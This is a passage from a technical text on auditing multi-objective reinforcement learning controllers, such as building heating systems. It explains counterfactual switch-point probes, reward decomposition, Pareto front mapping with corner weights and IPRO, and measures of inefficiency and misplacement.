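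Buchanan and Foster tested whether these preferences stay the same when irrelevant details change. They showed the models two identical portfolios labelled A and B. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at roughly 58 to 42, while GPT-4o chose one label more than 99 per cent of the time. To remove this effect from the estimates, they presented every pair twice with the labels swapped and took half the difference between the two log-odds. The label's effect is the same both times, so the subtraction cancels it, while the portfolios' effect changes sign and remains.

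They argue that the bias has no economic consequence because it matters only when the portfolios are the same. That may understate the problem, since they also report that position can change the value a model attaches to an option, with visible effects when the model is nearly indifferent. An auditor who always listed the safer portfolio first could mistake a preference for the letter A for a preference for safety.

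Swapping labels doesn't correct for the effect of adding an option to the menu. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than the other two should leave the odds between those two unchanged. On the researchers' index, where 1 means no change, the models scored from 0.12 (Gemma 4) to 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B). A score of 0.12 means the odds shifted by a factor of about 15. If the third option only makes a model more or less decisive, β changes but the exchange rate doesn't. If it changes how much risk counts relative to return, the exchange rate is specific to the menu. The index can't distinguish these cases, but estimating b separately from two-option and three-option menus would.

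The models were otherwise consistent. All of them preferred a portfolio with higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were almost free of cycles. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, with no cycle in 86 per cent of the triples tested.

Buchanan and Foster also ran a test with known preferences. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets, b = 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) and b = 0.0045, and report that its choices then matched the targets with high precision. This is close to the check an auditor would want, because the trade-off was set in advance and then measured from behaviour. But it is an easier case than a controller, because the training directly set the log-odds of the choices, which the regression measures. Operators' weights affect choices only through a reward and a long training run. Rolland and colleagues recovered known weights in an economic model with long-term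 consequences, but its agents followed the assumed noise exactly. If an auditor has already trained building controllers for known weights to calibrate the regret, they could also estimate the exchange rate from those controllers' choices and compare it with the configured one.

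## Probing the policy with counterfactual situations

The heating system in the last section always preheated when avoiding a degree-hour took 2 kWh and never when it took 4, so its threshold lies somewhere between the two. Another winter of the same mornings would not narrow that range. An auditor who can query the policy can instead make up a morning on which avoiding a degree-hour takes 3 kWh and see whether the system preheats.

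Logs often contain few mornings like that. Many of the 35,040 decisions in the simulated office's year fall at night or in mild weather, when one setting is better on both objectives or the difference is trivial. A competent controller also avoids situations that require hard choices. If it preheats reliably, it seldom faces a full, cold office at 8 a.m., although its behaviour then would reveal a lot about its priorities.

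Picking out the most consequential decisions in a log helps only partly. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) summarises an agent's behaviour by showing users states with a large gap in value between the best and the worst action. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) similarly explains a robot's actions only in "critical" states, where the choice greatly affects performance. But the gap in value may be large because one action is bad for every objective, and then the auditor learns nothing about the trade-off from the choice. The auditor needs states where one action is better for comfort, another is better for energy, and the policy is close to indifferent.

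### Finding the switch point

To measure an exchange rate with counterfactual probes, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a state and two actions, one better for comfort and the other for energy.
2. Change an input that affects what is at stake on one objective, such as the forecast for the afternoon, and leave the rest of the state alone.
3. Query the policy at different values of that input until its choice switches between two nearby values.
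4. Use a simulator to estimate ΔQ, the difference between the two actions on each objective, at the switch point.
5. Solve w·ΔQ = 0 for the exchange rate, since an optimal policy switches where the two actions have equal weighted value.

Suppose an office controller decides at 6 a.m. whether to spend 3 kWh on pre-cooling. By changing the forecast, the auditor can vary the discomfort that pre-cooling would avoid from 0 to 8 degree-hours. The auditor starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time. The controller pre-cools at 4 degree-hours and at 2, but not at 1. It pre-cools at 1.5, but not at 1.25, 1.375 or 1.4375. These seven probes place the switch point in an interval 0.0625 degree-hours wide, just below 1.5. Taking it as 1.5 gives

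1.5 · w_comfort − 3 · w_energy = 0

so one degree-hour is worth 2 kWh. Using both ends of the interval, the rate lies between 2.00 and 2.09.

The simulator's error can easily exceed this. If pre-cooling actually avoids 1.25 degree-hours when the simulator's estimate is 1.5, the rate is 2.4. The auditor also has to recompute both entries of ΔQ at the switch point, because a hotter afternoon may change how much energy pre-cooling uses as well as how many degree-hours it avoids. Without a simulator, the auditor might learn that the controller starts pre-cooling at a forecast of 29 °C, but not how many degree-hours that saves. Testing a language model doesn't require a simulator, because the auditor can state the stakes in the question, as in Buchanan and Foster's pairs of portfolios.

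Bisection assumes that the policy switches only once. A neural network may pre-cool at 2 degree-hours, stop at 3 and start again at 4, and bisection would find only one of these switches. A few evenly spaced probes beforehand can reveal such behaviour. If the controller has many settings, the auditor should also check that the policy switches directly between the two being compared, without choosing a third along the way.

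A stochastic policy has no sharp switch, so under the noisy-choice model the auditor looks for the stake at which the policy pre-cools half of the time. Suppose the policy's coefficients are 1.2 per degree-hour and 0.6 per kWh, again a rate of 2. At 1.75 degree-hours it pre-cools 57 per cent of the time, and the auditor needs about 170 trials before the usual 95 per cent margin of error is as small as the difference from 50 per cent. Deciding each step of the bisection on a single trial could send the search into the wrong half, and later steps could not correct the error. Spreading the trials over several stakes and fitting the logistic curve from the last section is safer. If the auditor can read the action probabilities directly, one query per stake is enough.

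A well-trained controller may switch in slightly the wrong place, because choosing the worse of two nearly tied options loses little reward. Suppose the controller's reward treats a degree-hour as equivalent to 2 kWh, but it starts pre-cooling at 1.8 degree-hours instead of 1.5. It loses at most 0.3 degree-hours, equivalent to 0.6 kWh, and only on mornings that fall between the two values. Training may not correct such a small error, yet the auditor would infer a rate of 1.67 kWh per degree-hour. One switch point is therefore weak evidence about the weights, so the auditor should measure several.

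### One exchange rate or several

Repeating the probe in other states also tests whether a single exchange rate describes the policy. Suppose the auditor finds three situations in which pre-cooling costs 3, 6 and 12 kWh, for example because the chiller is less efficient when the air outside is hot. Four kinds of controller would behave quite differently:

| How the controller decides | Switch point at 3 kWh | At 6 kWh | At 12 kWh | Implied kWh per degree-hour |
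|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1.5 degree-hours | 3 | 6 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Pre-cools if it expects 1.5 degree-hours of discomfort | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2, 4, 8 |
| Comfort always comes first | 0 | 0 | 0 | unlimited |
| Energy always comes first | none | none | none | 0 |

Probing only at 3 kWh can't distinguish the controller with fixed weights from the one with a comfort threshold. For the controller with the threshold, "2 kWh per degree-hour" is correct in one situation but wrong by a factor of four in another.

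The rate can vary even when the weights are fixed. With a squared comfort penalty like that of Taboga and colleagues, a controller with fixed weights uses more energy to avoid a degree-hour the further the building is from its target temperature. Before concluding that a policy has no fixed weights, the auditor should recompute ΔQ with the actual penalty, or try a few plausible ones if the formula is secret. Some scatter will remain even then, and the regret calculation described earlier can test whether one set of weights fits all the probes within a tolerance.

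Probes also help separate what a policy values from how common each reward is. Septon and colleagues trained agents to play Pac-Man, where eating a normal pill earns 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. The agent with equal weights on all rewards concentrated on normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them. An observer who counted the pills and ghosts it ate might conclude that it valued normal pills most. A probe that offered one normal pill in one direction and one power pill in the other, with everything else equal, would remove the effect of how common they are.

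### Weights and rules that exclude an action

Some rules forbid an action whatever the benefit, and a weighted sum can imitate such a rule only up to a point. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse an agent that either completes a task or observes a rule of conduct. Their example is an assistant that has to decide whether to share a document. The urgency of the request raises the task stakes, u_T, and the sensitivity of the document raises the conduct stakes, u_C. What they call a *fixed linear policy* completes the task with probability

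1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_T · u_T − θ_C · u_C)))

where θ_T and θ_C are its fixed weights. The probability passes one half when u_T exceeds θ_C · u_C / θ_T, which Brennan and colleagues call the policy's price. If θ_T is positive, every rule has a finite price, and a sufficiently urgent request will almost certainly get the document shared. If θ_T is zero, there is no price, but the policy then never completes a task with probability above one half, however harmless the task.

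In the numerical example, the task and conduct stakes both range from 0.25 to 3, and humans never reward completing the task when the conduct stakes are 2 or more. The best-fitting weights are 2.18 on the task and 2.98 on conduct. With these weights, the task stakes would have to be 2.98 × 2.5 / 2.18, or about 3.4, to offset conduct stakes of 2.5.

For comparison, their *learned policy* has no weights. In each situation it completes the task about as often as humans have rewarded that there, starting from a prior guess of one half. The table applies their formulas to conduct stakes of 2.5, after enough training for the learned policy to have met each situation about 139 times:

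| Task stakes | Fixed linear policy | Learned policy | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 4 (never met in training) | 78% | 50% | 0% |

The fixed linear policy's threshold, at task stakes of 3.4, lies outside the range of stakes in training. If an auditor stayed within that range and saw only each policy's most probable action, all three policies would appear to follow an absolute rule. The action probabilities distinguish the fixed linear policy at lower stakes, because its probability of breaking the rule rises with the task stakes. The auditor can also halve the conduct stakes, which halves the fixed linear policy's threshold to 1.7 but does not affect a prohibition.

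No number of probes can prove that a policy would never take an action, since it might do so at stakes higher than any tested. The auditor can report only a lower bound on the stakes at which the policy would take it. It may be easier to look in the software for a rule that excludes the action, such as code that removes it from the options before the policy chooses.

### Who acts after the changed action

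The value of pre-cooling at 6 a.m. depends on what happens during the rest of the day. It might avoid 1.5 degree-hours if the controller then keeps warm air out, but only 0.5 if the controller returns to its usual routine and ventilates heavily at 8. If pre-cooling uses 3 kWh and the policy's choice switches at this point, the implied trade-off would be 2 kWh per degree-hour on the first assumption and 6 on the second. ΔQ therefore has no definite value until the auditor specifies which policy makes the later decisions, a difficulty we call the *continuation problem*.

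If the policy is optimal for its weights, its own later decisions are also the best ones, so there is no difference. For an imperfect policy the difference can be large. *When Is Inaction a Mistake?* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured it for trading policies trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each policy sees a noisy signal of future returns, holds a long position, a short position or none, and pays a fee whenever it changes position. A near-exact reference solution, which can use the whole history of signals, often trades where the policy does nothing. An auditor who trusted this comparison might infer that the policy gives too much weight to fees.

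Their audit has four stages and leaves the policies unchanged. The results are for 50 policies in a simulated market where the noise is as large as the signal. The audit flags a policy if its inaction gives up more than a tenth of the advantage available from trading.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare the policy with the reference in the states it actually visits | 49 of 50 policies flagged |
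| Average the reference's values over everything the policy cannot observe | 38 of 50 flagged |
| Change one action, then let the old policy resume | The trade becomes worse than inaction for 99.3% of the missed advantage |
| Use the new decision rule at every step | All 50 policies improve, by 0.245 per step on average |

The average regret of 0.293 per decision in the first comparison consists of 0.099 from missing information and 0.193 from choosing differently on the same information. Up to a third of what looks like excessive dislike of fees could therefore be due to missing information. A building controller that can't see tomorrow's occupancy would similarly seem to neglect comfort if the auditor computed ΔQ from the actual occupancy.

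The last two results are compatible because they concern different changes. An isolated trade incurs a fee immediately and leaves a position that the old policy may then handle badly. A new rule used throughout can also decide when to close the position. Zeng and colleagues also tried an intermediate rule, which always chooses the action that would be best if the old policy resumed afterwards. It improved all 50 policies, but only by 0.024 per step, a tenth of the gain from the other rule.

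When estimating weights, it is natural to let the old policy resume after the probed action if the auditor wants to know whether a single decision makes sense given the controller's other habits. The revealed set, however, compares whole policies. If a policy observes the full state and no single change of action in any state would improve it, the policy is optimal, so testing single actions and testing whole policies give the same answer. This is not guaranteed with partial information, where a policy could pass every single-action probe for a set of weights and still have substantial regret under them. The auditor should state which continuation the estimate uses and, if a simulator is available, also test whole policies.

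Zeng and colleagues checked the diagnosis by deliberately breaking simulated decision rules. When they hid information from an otherwise sensible rule, the audit attributed all the regret to missing information. When they prevented it from trading, the audit attributed all the regret to the choice of action. These results support the calculation, but real policies may combine several faults, and the calculation requires a market model that the auditor can solve almost exactly.

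Zeng and colleagues also applied the idea behind the last stage to historical Bitcoin prices. They trained 50 policies on data from 2021 to 2023, then used data from 2024 to choose a simple rule that overrides inaction when buying or selling pressure is strong and holds the new position for an hour. In 2025, the rule improved 46 of the 50 policies and raised the mean net reward by 135.03 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) a day. Net reward rose because costs fell by 138.74 basis points, while gross reward fell by 3.71. The rule helped by making the policies change position less, so the improvement is not evidence that they had been too inactive.

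### Splitting an action's value by objective

Some controllers already compute a separate value for each objective. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues train such agents so that users can see why they choose an action. The agent adds up its predictions for the separate rewards and picks the action with the highest total. The *reward difference explanation* lists the difference between two actions in predicted reward of each type. This is ΔQ with the weights already included.

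Since the list may be long, Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose that, compared with waiting, pre-cooling scores 6 more on comfort and 2 more on air quality, but 4 less on energy and 1 less on compressor wear. The disadvantages add up to 5, so comfort alone is sufficient. They define the critical disadvantages by a similar rule, which picks out energy here.

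These values are informative only if all components are estimated for the same later behaviour. In an earlier method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), each component learns as if all later decisions will maximise that component's reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues show the problem in a small grid with gold and a treasure that ends the episode. Right next to the treasure, the HRA agent keeps walking into a wall and gets neither, because its gold component predicts that it can still go back for the gold and its treasure component predicts that it will still get the treasure. Their method updates every component for the action with the highest total, and they prove that in small problems the components converge to the true values under the optimal policy.

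In one study of a simulated moon landing, shaping rewards, which look like temporary training aids, dominated the agents' decisions. Near the landing pad, the agents preferred to fire the main engine mostly because of shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad, while the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. Exact potential-based shaping would cancel out when comparing the values of two actions, so either these rewards were not exactly potential-based or the network's predictions were inaccurate. Either way, an auditor who knew only the official objectives would have missed the rewards that drove the agents' choices.

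Septon and colleagues tested whether such displays help people work out an agent's priorities. In two user studies with driving and Pac-Man agents, showing the decomposed values helped more than showing summaries of important states, although the summaries also helped when an agent's preferences were nearly equal. However, the agents used HRA, so the displayed values determined their choices but may not have matched the rewards they went on to collect. Participants also only had to rank priorities, which is easier than estimating an exchange rate.

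Displaying values in this way requires access to the controller's internals or a specially trained agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an alternative by Bica and colleagues, who infer an expert's preferences over the outcomes that different actions would have produced. This is closer to the auditor's position, since it requires observing only the expert's choices.

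### Contrasting whole policies

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain a plan by comparing it with rejected alternatives. Their robot delivers packages in a building and tries to limit its travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each objective that could be improved, the program looks for another efficient route that does so. To find one, it sets a stricter limit on that objective and minimises the weighted cost of the others, keeping only a small weight on the first. It then uses a standard sentence to state what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and that the improvement isn't worth the worsening.

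In one of their examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If nothing else differs, the robot values avoiding a collision at 12.5 minutes or more. Rejecting a slower route with fewer expected collisions would give an upper bound. This comparison covers complete policies, so unlike a single-action probe, it doesn't need to specify which policy acts afterwards.

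Sukkerd and colleagues choose alternatives that differ noticeably from the plan, because people learn little from nearly identical routes. An auditor who wants a precise exchange rate should instead use the closest efficient alternatives on either side of the plan, which give the tightest bounds. The explanations also start from the planner's own weights and model. When a controller's weights are unknown, the comparison doesn't establish the last clause of the standard sentence, that the improvement isn't worth it, so that clause is an assumption about the controller.

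They tested the explanations on 99 people, each of whom judged three plans. Participants received a price for each objective, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and had to decide whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. With explanations, the odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high. For a typical participant and question, their fitted model implies the following:

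| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan matches the prices | 68% correct | 89% correct |
| Plan follows other priorities | 44% correct | 75% correct |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance at detecting a plan with the wrong priorities, although they could see the route and its expected results. They were about as confident as when the plan was right. An operator who reviews only the controller's own results, without alternatives to compare, could easily make the same mistake.

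### Choosing the next test

Each probe takes time to run, particularly if it requires many simulated days, so the auditor should choose the probes that rule out the most candidate trade-offs. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can choose the environments in which an agent acts. In one of their mazes, the agent always takes the shortest route to square x. Some of these routes pass through square y, so the observer can't tell whether y is rewarding too. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y instead. This shows that y is rewarding and limits how much more x can be worth.

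If the observer can build any environment, they can recover the whole reward function with a version of bisection. The observer first finds the best and worst states through a series of pairwise choices. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and entering a lottery that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the value of staying. Because the observer can test all states in the same environment, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of one per cent of the range, about 21 environments are enough.

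When the choice of environments is limited, Amin and Singh choose greedily. For each candidate, they consider the least informative behaviour the agent could show, then pick the environment where even that behaviour would rule out the largest volume of possible rewards. They tested an approximate version on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The observer could only move walls. After 25 rounds, the largest error for any square was 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The best result from a single maze was above 5. An error of 0.97 could leave the observer unable to tell a square worth 1 from an empty one.

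*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to reduce this ambiguity, with the aim of generalising to new ones.

Like the earlier results on multiple environments, these methods assume that the agent finds the best policy for each new environment, which a fixed controller does not do. For a fixed controller, the auditor can use the greedy rule to choose probes. With two objectives, the rule reduces to bisection. With three, such as comfort, energy and air quality, the possible weights form a triangle, and each probe cuts it along a straight line. The most useful next probe minimizes the larger of the two areas that could remain.

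### Situations the policy has never met

A serious objection to such probing is that a network's behaviour in artificial situations may have nothing to do with its training. If an auditor sets the forecast to 45 °C in January, the controller will still choose an action, but the choice may be arbitrary.

Testing a policy outside its training range can produce a false exchange rate, as Brennan and colleagues' learned policy shows. The policy has no exchange rate, and its probability of completing the forbidden task stays at 0.7 per cent across the task stakes it met in training. At stakes above 3, which it never met, it falls back on its prior guess of one half. An auditor who increased the stakes would see the probability jump at 3 and might take that for the exchange rate, though 3 is only where the training range ended. A network would probably generalise more smoothly, but a switch point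 near the edge of its training range is suspect for the same reason.

The simplest precaution is to create situations by simulating their causes. Overwriting the forecast while leaving the other readings alone may produce a combination of inputs that never occurs. If the auditor instead runs the simulator with the weather of a real hot day, the indoor temperature, forecast and power draw will be consistent with each other. This gives the auditor less control because several stakes change at once, so the auditor has to compute ΔQ separately for each such day.

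The auditor can also start from states that the policy reaches. Septon and colleagues extracted their driving agents' important states from 2,000 simulated runs of each agent. An auditor could search similar runs for states where the objectives conflict, then change the stakes only slightly. Weighting the results by how often the policy visits each state shows whether a disagreement matters in operation. In a version of Zeng and colleagues' market without observation noise, the reference flagged the same 11 of 50 policies whether states were weighted by a common standard or by how often each policy visited them. The disagreement there did not come from situations that the policies never reached.

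If neither approach is possible, the auditor can do a rough check by slightly changing inputs that shouldn't matter. Suppose changing the reading in an unused storeroom by half a degree moves the switch point for pre-cooling from 1.5 to 4 degree-hours. The auditor should then not report an exchange rate for that state. The result is still worth keeping if the building could ever produce such readings, because it describes what the controller would do, and ordinary probes can easily miss such rare behaviour.

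## Mapping the Pareto front and locating the policy on it

An auditor can measure a controller's switch points precisely and still not know whether another controller would have kept the building warmer on less energy. Finding out requires a comparison with what was achievable. With a simulator and the formulas for the objectives, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Obtain reference policies that are efficient and spread along the whole Pareto front.
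2. Run the audited policy and the reference policies through the same simulated winters, and average each policy's return on every objective.
3. Compute a confidence interval for each difference between the audited policy and a reference policy.
4. Work out how far the audited policy falls short of the front, and which part of the front it is closest to.

Testing every policy on the same winters removes most of the noise from the comparison, because a cold winter makes all of them look worse. Suppose a policy's comfort score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across winters, but the difference between two policies in the same winter has a standard deviation of only 0.5. After 36 winters, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 0.16 points. If each policy were tested on its own random winters, it would be about 0.7.

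Most of the work is in the first step.

### Training a policy for each weight

The simplest way to build the reference set is to train a separate policy for each weight in a grid. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* for a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating, using twelve weights on discomfort from 0.02 to 2. With their scaling constants and a floor area of 192 square metres, a weight of w makes one degree-hour of discomfort worth 4w kWh, so the grid covers exchange rates from 0.08 to 8 kWh per degree-hour.

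They trained two reinforcement learning algorithms at every weight, with five runs each. Each run lasted 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, or about 34 years of simulated operation. To choose the training settings for each weight and algorithm, they tried 128 combinations on three networks each and stopped the weaker half at two checkpoints. This search took roughly 900 million steps per algorithm, compared with 72 million for the final runs. To make it feasible, they rewrote the simulator to run 128 copies in parallel. An auditor who skipped the search would save most of the computation, but might get reference policies worse than the controller under audit.

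### Corner weights

An evenly spaced grid also wastes training runs wherever the best policy stays the same. In the heating example, the auditor can instead start with comfort weights of 1 and 0, which produce A (10, 0) and C (0, 10). Both score 5 at a weight of 0.5. Training at that weight produces B (7, 6), which scores 6.5. B ties with A at 2/3 and with C at 4/11, and training at those weights finds nothing better, so the search ends after five runs.

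The weights at which the best known policy changes are called *corner weights*, and by convention they include the extremes. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, rely on a theorem by Diederik Roijers that the largest loss from an incomplete set of policies always occurs at a corner weight. Between two adjacent corners, the best known score is linear in w and the best attainable score is convex, so the gap between them is largest at one of the ends.

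Alegre and colleagues also prove a guarantee for imperfect training. If every run ends within ε of the best possible score for its weights, then once no untested corner weights remain, the loss is at most ε at any weight. The audited policy's true regret then exceeds the computed regret by at most ε. But ε is usually unknown. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which uses corner weights to train neural networks, gives no such bound because the true set of best policies is unknown.

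When there are several corner weights, the auditor must choose which to try first. *Optimistic linear support* picks the one with the largest potential improvement. Alegre and colleagues instead combine the policies found so far. In each state, the combined policy takes the action that any of them rates highest for the given weights, which guarantees a score at least as good as the best of them. Their method trains next at the corner where the combined policy improves most on the individual ones. On Deep Sea Treasure, with only 4,000 steps per iteration, a method based on the optimistic rule kept adding poor policies to its set and then chose the wrong weights, while Alegre and colleagues' method quickly reached a maximum loss near zero. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) and *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical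 Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) also use corner weights to decide what to train next.

If a vendor supplies several finished policies, the auditor can compute corner weights from their returns without any training. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assigns weights to demonstrations in this way. The resulting weight ranges may be too wide, but not too narrow, because a policy missing from the set might have narrowed them.

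### One network for all weights

A single network that takes the weights as an input can replace the grid. Abels and colleagues train theirs on each recorded experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from those used earlier. Without the second update, the network tends to lose what it learned about earlier trade-offs.

On the mining task, when the weights changed every 50,000 steps, the average regret towards the end of training was 0.068 for the single network and 0.063 for a set of separate networks. When the weights kept shifting, the single network's regret was 0.064, while that of the separate networks was 0.709 because none of them had time to finish learning. An auditor can train each network for as long as necessary, so the first comparison is the relevant one. In that comparison, the single network learns faster but doesn't end up better.

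A shared network can also perform well at some trade-off weights and poorly at others, because training for one trade-off may interfere with training for another. Where the network is a poor reference, a wasteful controller will look efficient. The auditor should therefore train separate policies at a few weights as a check. The auditor should also confirm that the network's behaviour responds to its weight input, because standard measures can miss it when it doesn't.

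### Replacing weights with minimum requirements

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term *convex hull* for the policies that are optimal for some choice of weights. Training on weighted sums never produces undominated policies outside the convex hull, such as D, the heating policy with a return of (3, 7.5).

Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, developed *Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation* (IPRO) to find those too. It solves a sequence of single-objective problems with constraints:

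1. Maximise each objective separately. The best values form the top corner of a box, and a low estimate for each objective forms the bottom corner. The whole front lies inside.
2. Choose a *referent*, which is a corner of the region that the known policies dominate.
3. Search for an efficient policy that beats the referent on every objective.
4. If the search succeeds, add the policy to the front. Discard all points that it dominates, and all points that would beat it on every objective, since these must be unattainable.
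5. If the search fails, discard all points that would beat the referent on every objective.
6. Repeat until every point that might still be attainable is within a chosen tolerance of a known policy.

In the heating example, the first step finds A and C. The first referent is (0, 0), and the search finds B. This leaves two rectangles to explore, one between A and B and one between B and C. The second rectangle has its lower corner at (0, 6), so the next search requires some comfort and a saving above 6, and only D qualifies. Three more searches fail, and the algorithm stops with A, B, C and D.

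At every stage, IPRO gives an upper bound on the distance from the known policies to any policy it hasn't found. After IPRO finds B, the remaining rectangles have upper corners at (10, 6) and (7, 10). These corners differ from B by at most 4 points on either objective, so any undiscovered policy on the front is within 4 points of its nearest known neighbour. D is 3 points from C, which is within this bound.

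The search in step 3 can maximise the sum of the returns subject to a minimum on each. In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues instead maximise

min_j λ_j(v_j − r_j) + ρ · Σ_j λ_j(v_j − r_j)

where r is the referent, λ_j divides each objective by its range, and ρ is a small constant. The first term is the smallest margin over the referent, and the second favours policies that also do well on the other objectives.

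The guarantee requires this search to be exact. If training misses D, IPRO wrongly discards the area around it. The algorithm corrects such a mistake if a later policy contradicts the earlier failure, but otherwise the mistake remains.

Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO with three learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) on three small problems. The table gives the average error over five runs. The error is the largest distance from any policy on the front to the nearest policy IPRO found.

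| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | Reacher (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| Corner weights (Alegre and colleagues) | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning (one conditioned network) | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

This version of Deep Sea Treasure has concave regions in its front, so the last two methods, which rely on linear weights, can't find every policy. Linear weights did best in Minecart, the mining task of Abels and colleagues, whose front is convex by design. In Reacher, IPRO's error was five times as large with DQN as with A2C, so an auditor's choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the mapping method.

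The errors also depend on units. In Minecart, an error of 0.42 would be negligible for fuel, where scores can range from −200 to 0, but more than a quarter of the theoretical maximum for either ore.

*Divide and Conquer* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, limited each experiment to one processor core, 4 GB of memory and three days. With PPO, each search took between 7,500 and 30,000 steps, on top of some initial shared training. These are toy problems, and controlling a building needs far more computation.

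### The exchange rate from the slope

Going from A to B on the heating front gains 6 points of saving and loses 3 of comfort, a slope of 2. Going from B to C gains 4 points of saving and loses 7 of comfort, a slope of 0.57. These two slopes are the ends of B's range of exchange rates, and the corner weights of 2/3 and 4/11 express the same limits as weights. When the front contains many closely spaced policies, the slopes on either side of a policy are nearly equal, so the auditor can report a single rate.

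Liebeskind and colleagues' front curves so much that a trade-off rate measured in one part of it would be badly wrong in another. Energy use depended on the weight mainly when the weight was between about 0.05 and 0.4. At larger weights, little discomfort was left to remove, and the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour grew by about two orders of magnitude.

Slopes are also hard to estimate from a few points. Suppose two neighbouring policies in a building differ by 1 degree-hour and 4 kWh a day, and two policies further apart differ by 4 degree-hours and 12 kWh. In both cases, the differences are uncertain by 0.4 degree-hours and 2 kWh.

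| Policies compared | Estimated slope, kWh per degree-hour | Range allowed by the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 4 | 1.4 to 10 |
| Further apart | 3 | 2.3 to 3.9 |

The first range is too wide to be useful. The second is much narrower, but it describes the average slope over a longer stretch of the front and does not include the local slope of 4. The auditor can narrow the first range by running more winters, or fit a smooth convex curve through many reference policies.

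The training weights provide a check on the estimate. If two reference policies are optimal for exchange rates of 1 and 1.5 kWh per degree-hour, the slope between them must lie between 1 and 1.5. If the estimated slope is outside this range, either noise has distorted it or at least one policy is not optimal. On Liebeskind and colleagues' grid, neighbouring weights differ by a factor of about 1.5, so even perfect training would determine the rate between two neighbours only to within that factor.

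They also found that their two learning algorithms and a model predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the building, reached very similar results with somewhat different weights. The auditor should therefore take the exchange rate from the measured slope, not from the weight used to train the nearest reference policy.

Constrained training can estimate the slope directly. The auditor sets a limit on discomfort and trains a policy to minimise energy plus λ times discomfort, raising λ while discomfort exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. On a convex front, λ should settle at the local exchange rate. Liebeskind and colleagues trained some controllers this way but set the limit to zero, which no controller can meet because the house has no cooling and may start outside the comfort range. λ therefore rose to its cap of 100 and did not estimate the exchange rate. An auditor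 should set the limit to the discomfort that the audited policy produces.

### Inefficiency and misplacement

A policy can fail to match the operators' weights because it wastes return or because it is in the wrong place on the front. *Inefficiency* is its distance to the front. To measure it, look for the attainable policy that improves every objective by the largest equal amount:

inefficiency(π) = largest value of min_j (v_j(π′) − v_j(π)) over attainable policies π′

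When objectives have different units, dividing each difference by that objective's range makes the differences comparable. In the heating example, both ranges are 10, so this would not change the comparison. P has a return of (6, 5), and B's return is one point higher on each objective.

| Policy | Least regret over all weights | Inefficiency, deterministic policies only | Inefficiency, randomising allowed |
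|---|---|---|---|
| B (7, 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (3, 7.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P (6, 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first and last columns are the same because, by the minimax theorem, the least regret over all weights equals the largest equal gain available from any mixture of policies. Using least regret therefore assumes that randomising is an option. By this measure, D looks half as wasteful as P, although no deterministic policy in the example does better than D on both objectives.

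To establish that P is inefficient, the auditor needs the confidence intervals for both of P's differences from B to lie above zero. If the auditor compares P with many reference policies, one may appear to dominate P by chance, so the auditor should rerun both that policy and P on new winters.

The auditor can look for a policy that is better on every objective without mapping the whole front, by running one IPRO search with the audited policy's return vector as the referent. The search should find B for P and fail for D. If it finds a better policy, the result is convincing as long as that policy is still better on new winters. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because training may have missed it.

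*Misplacement* is the distance along the front between the policy's position and the one that the configured weights require. The auditor can express it as a difference in exchange rates or as regret. If the operators configured a comfort weight of 0.75, A is the best policy, with a score of 7.5. The total regret then splits into two parts:

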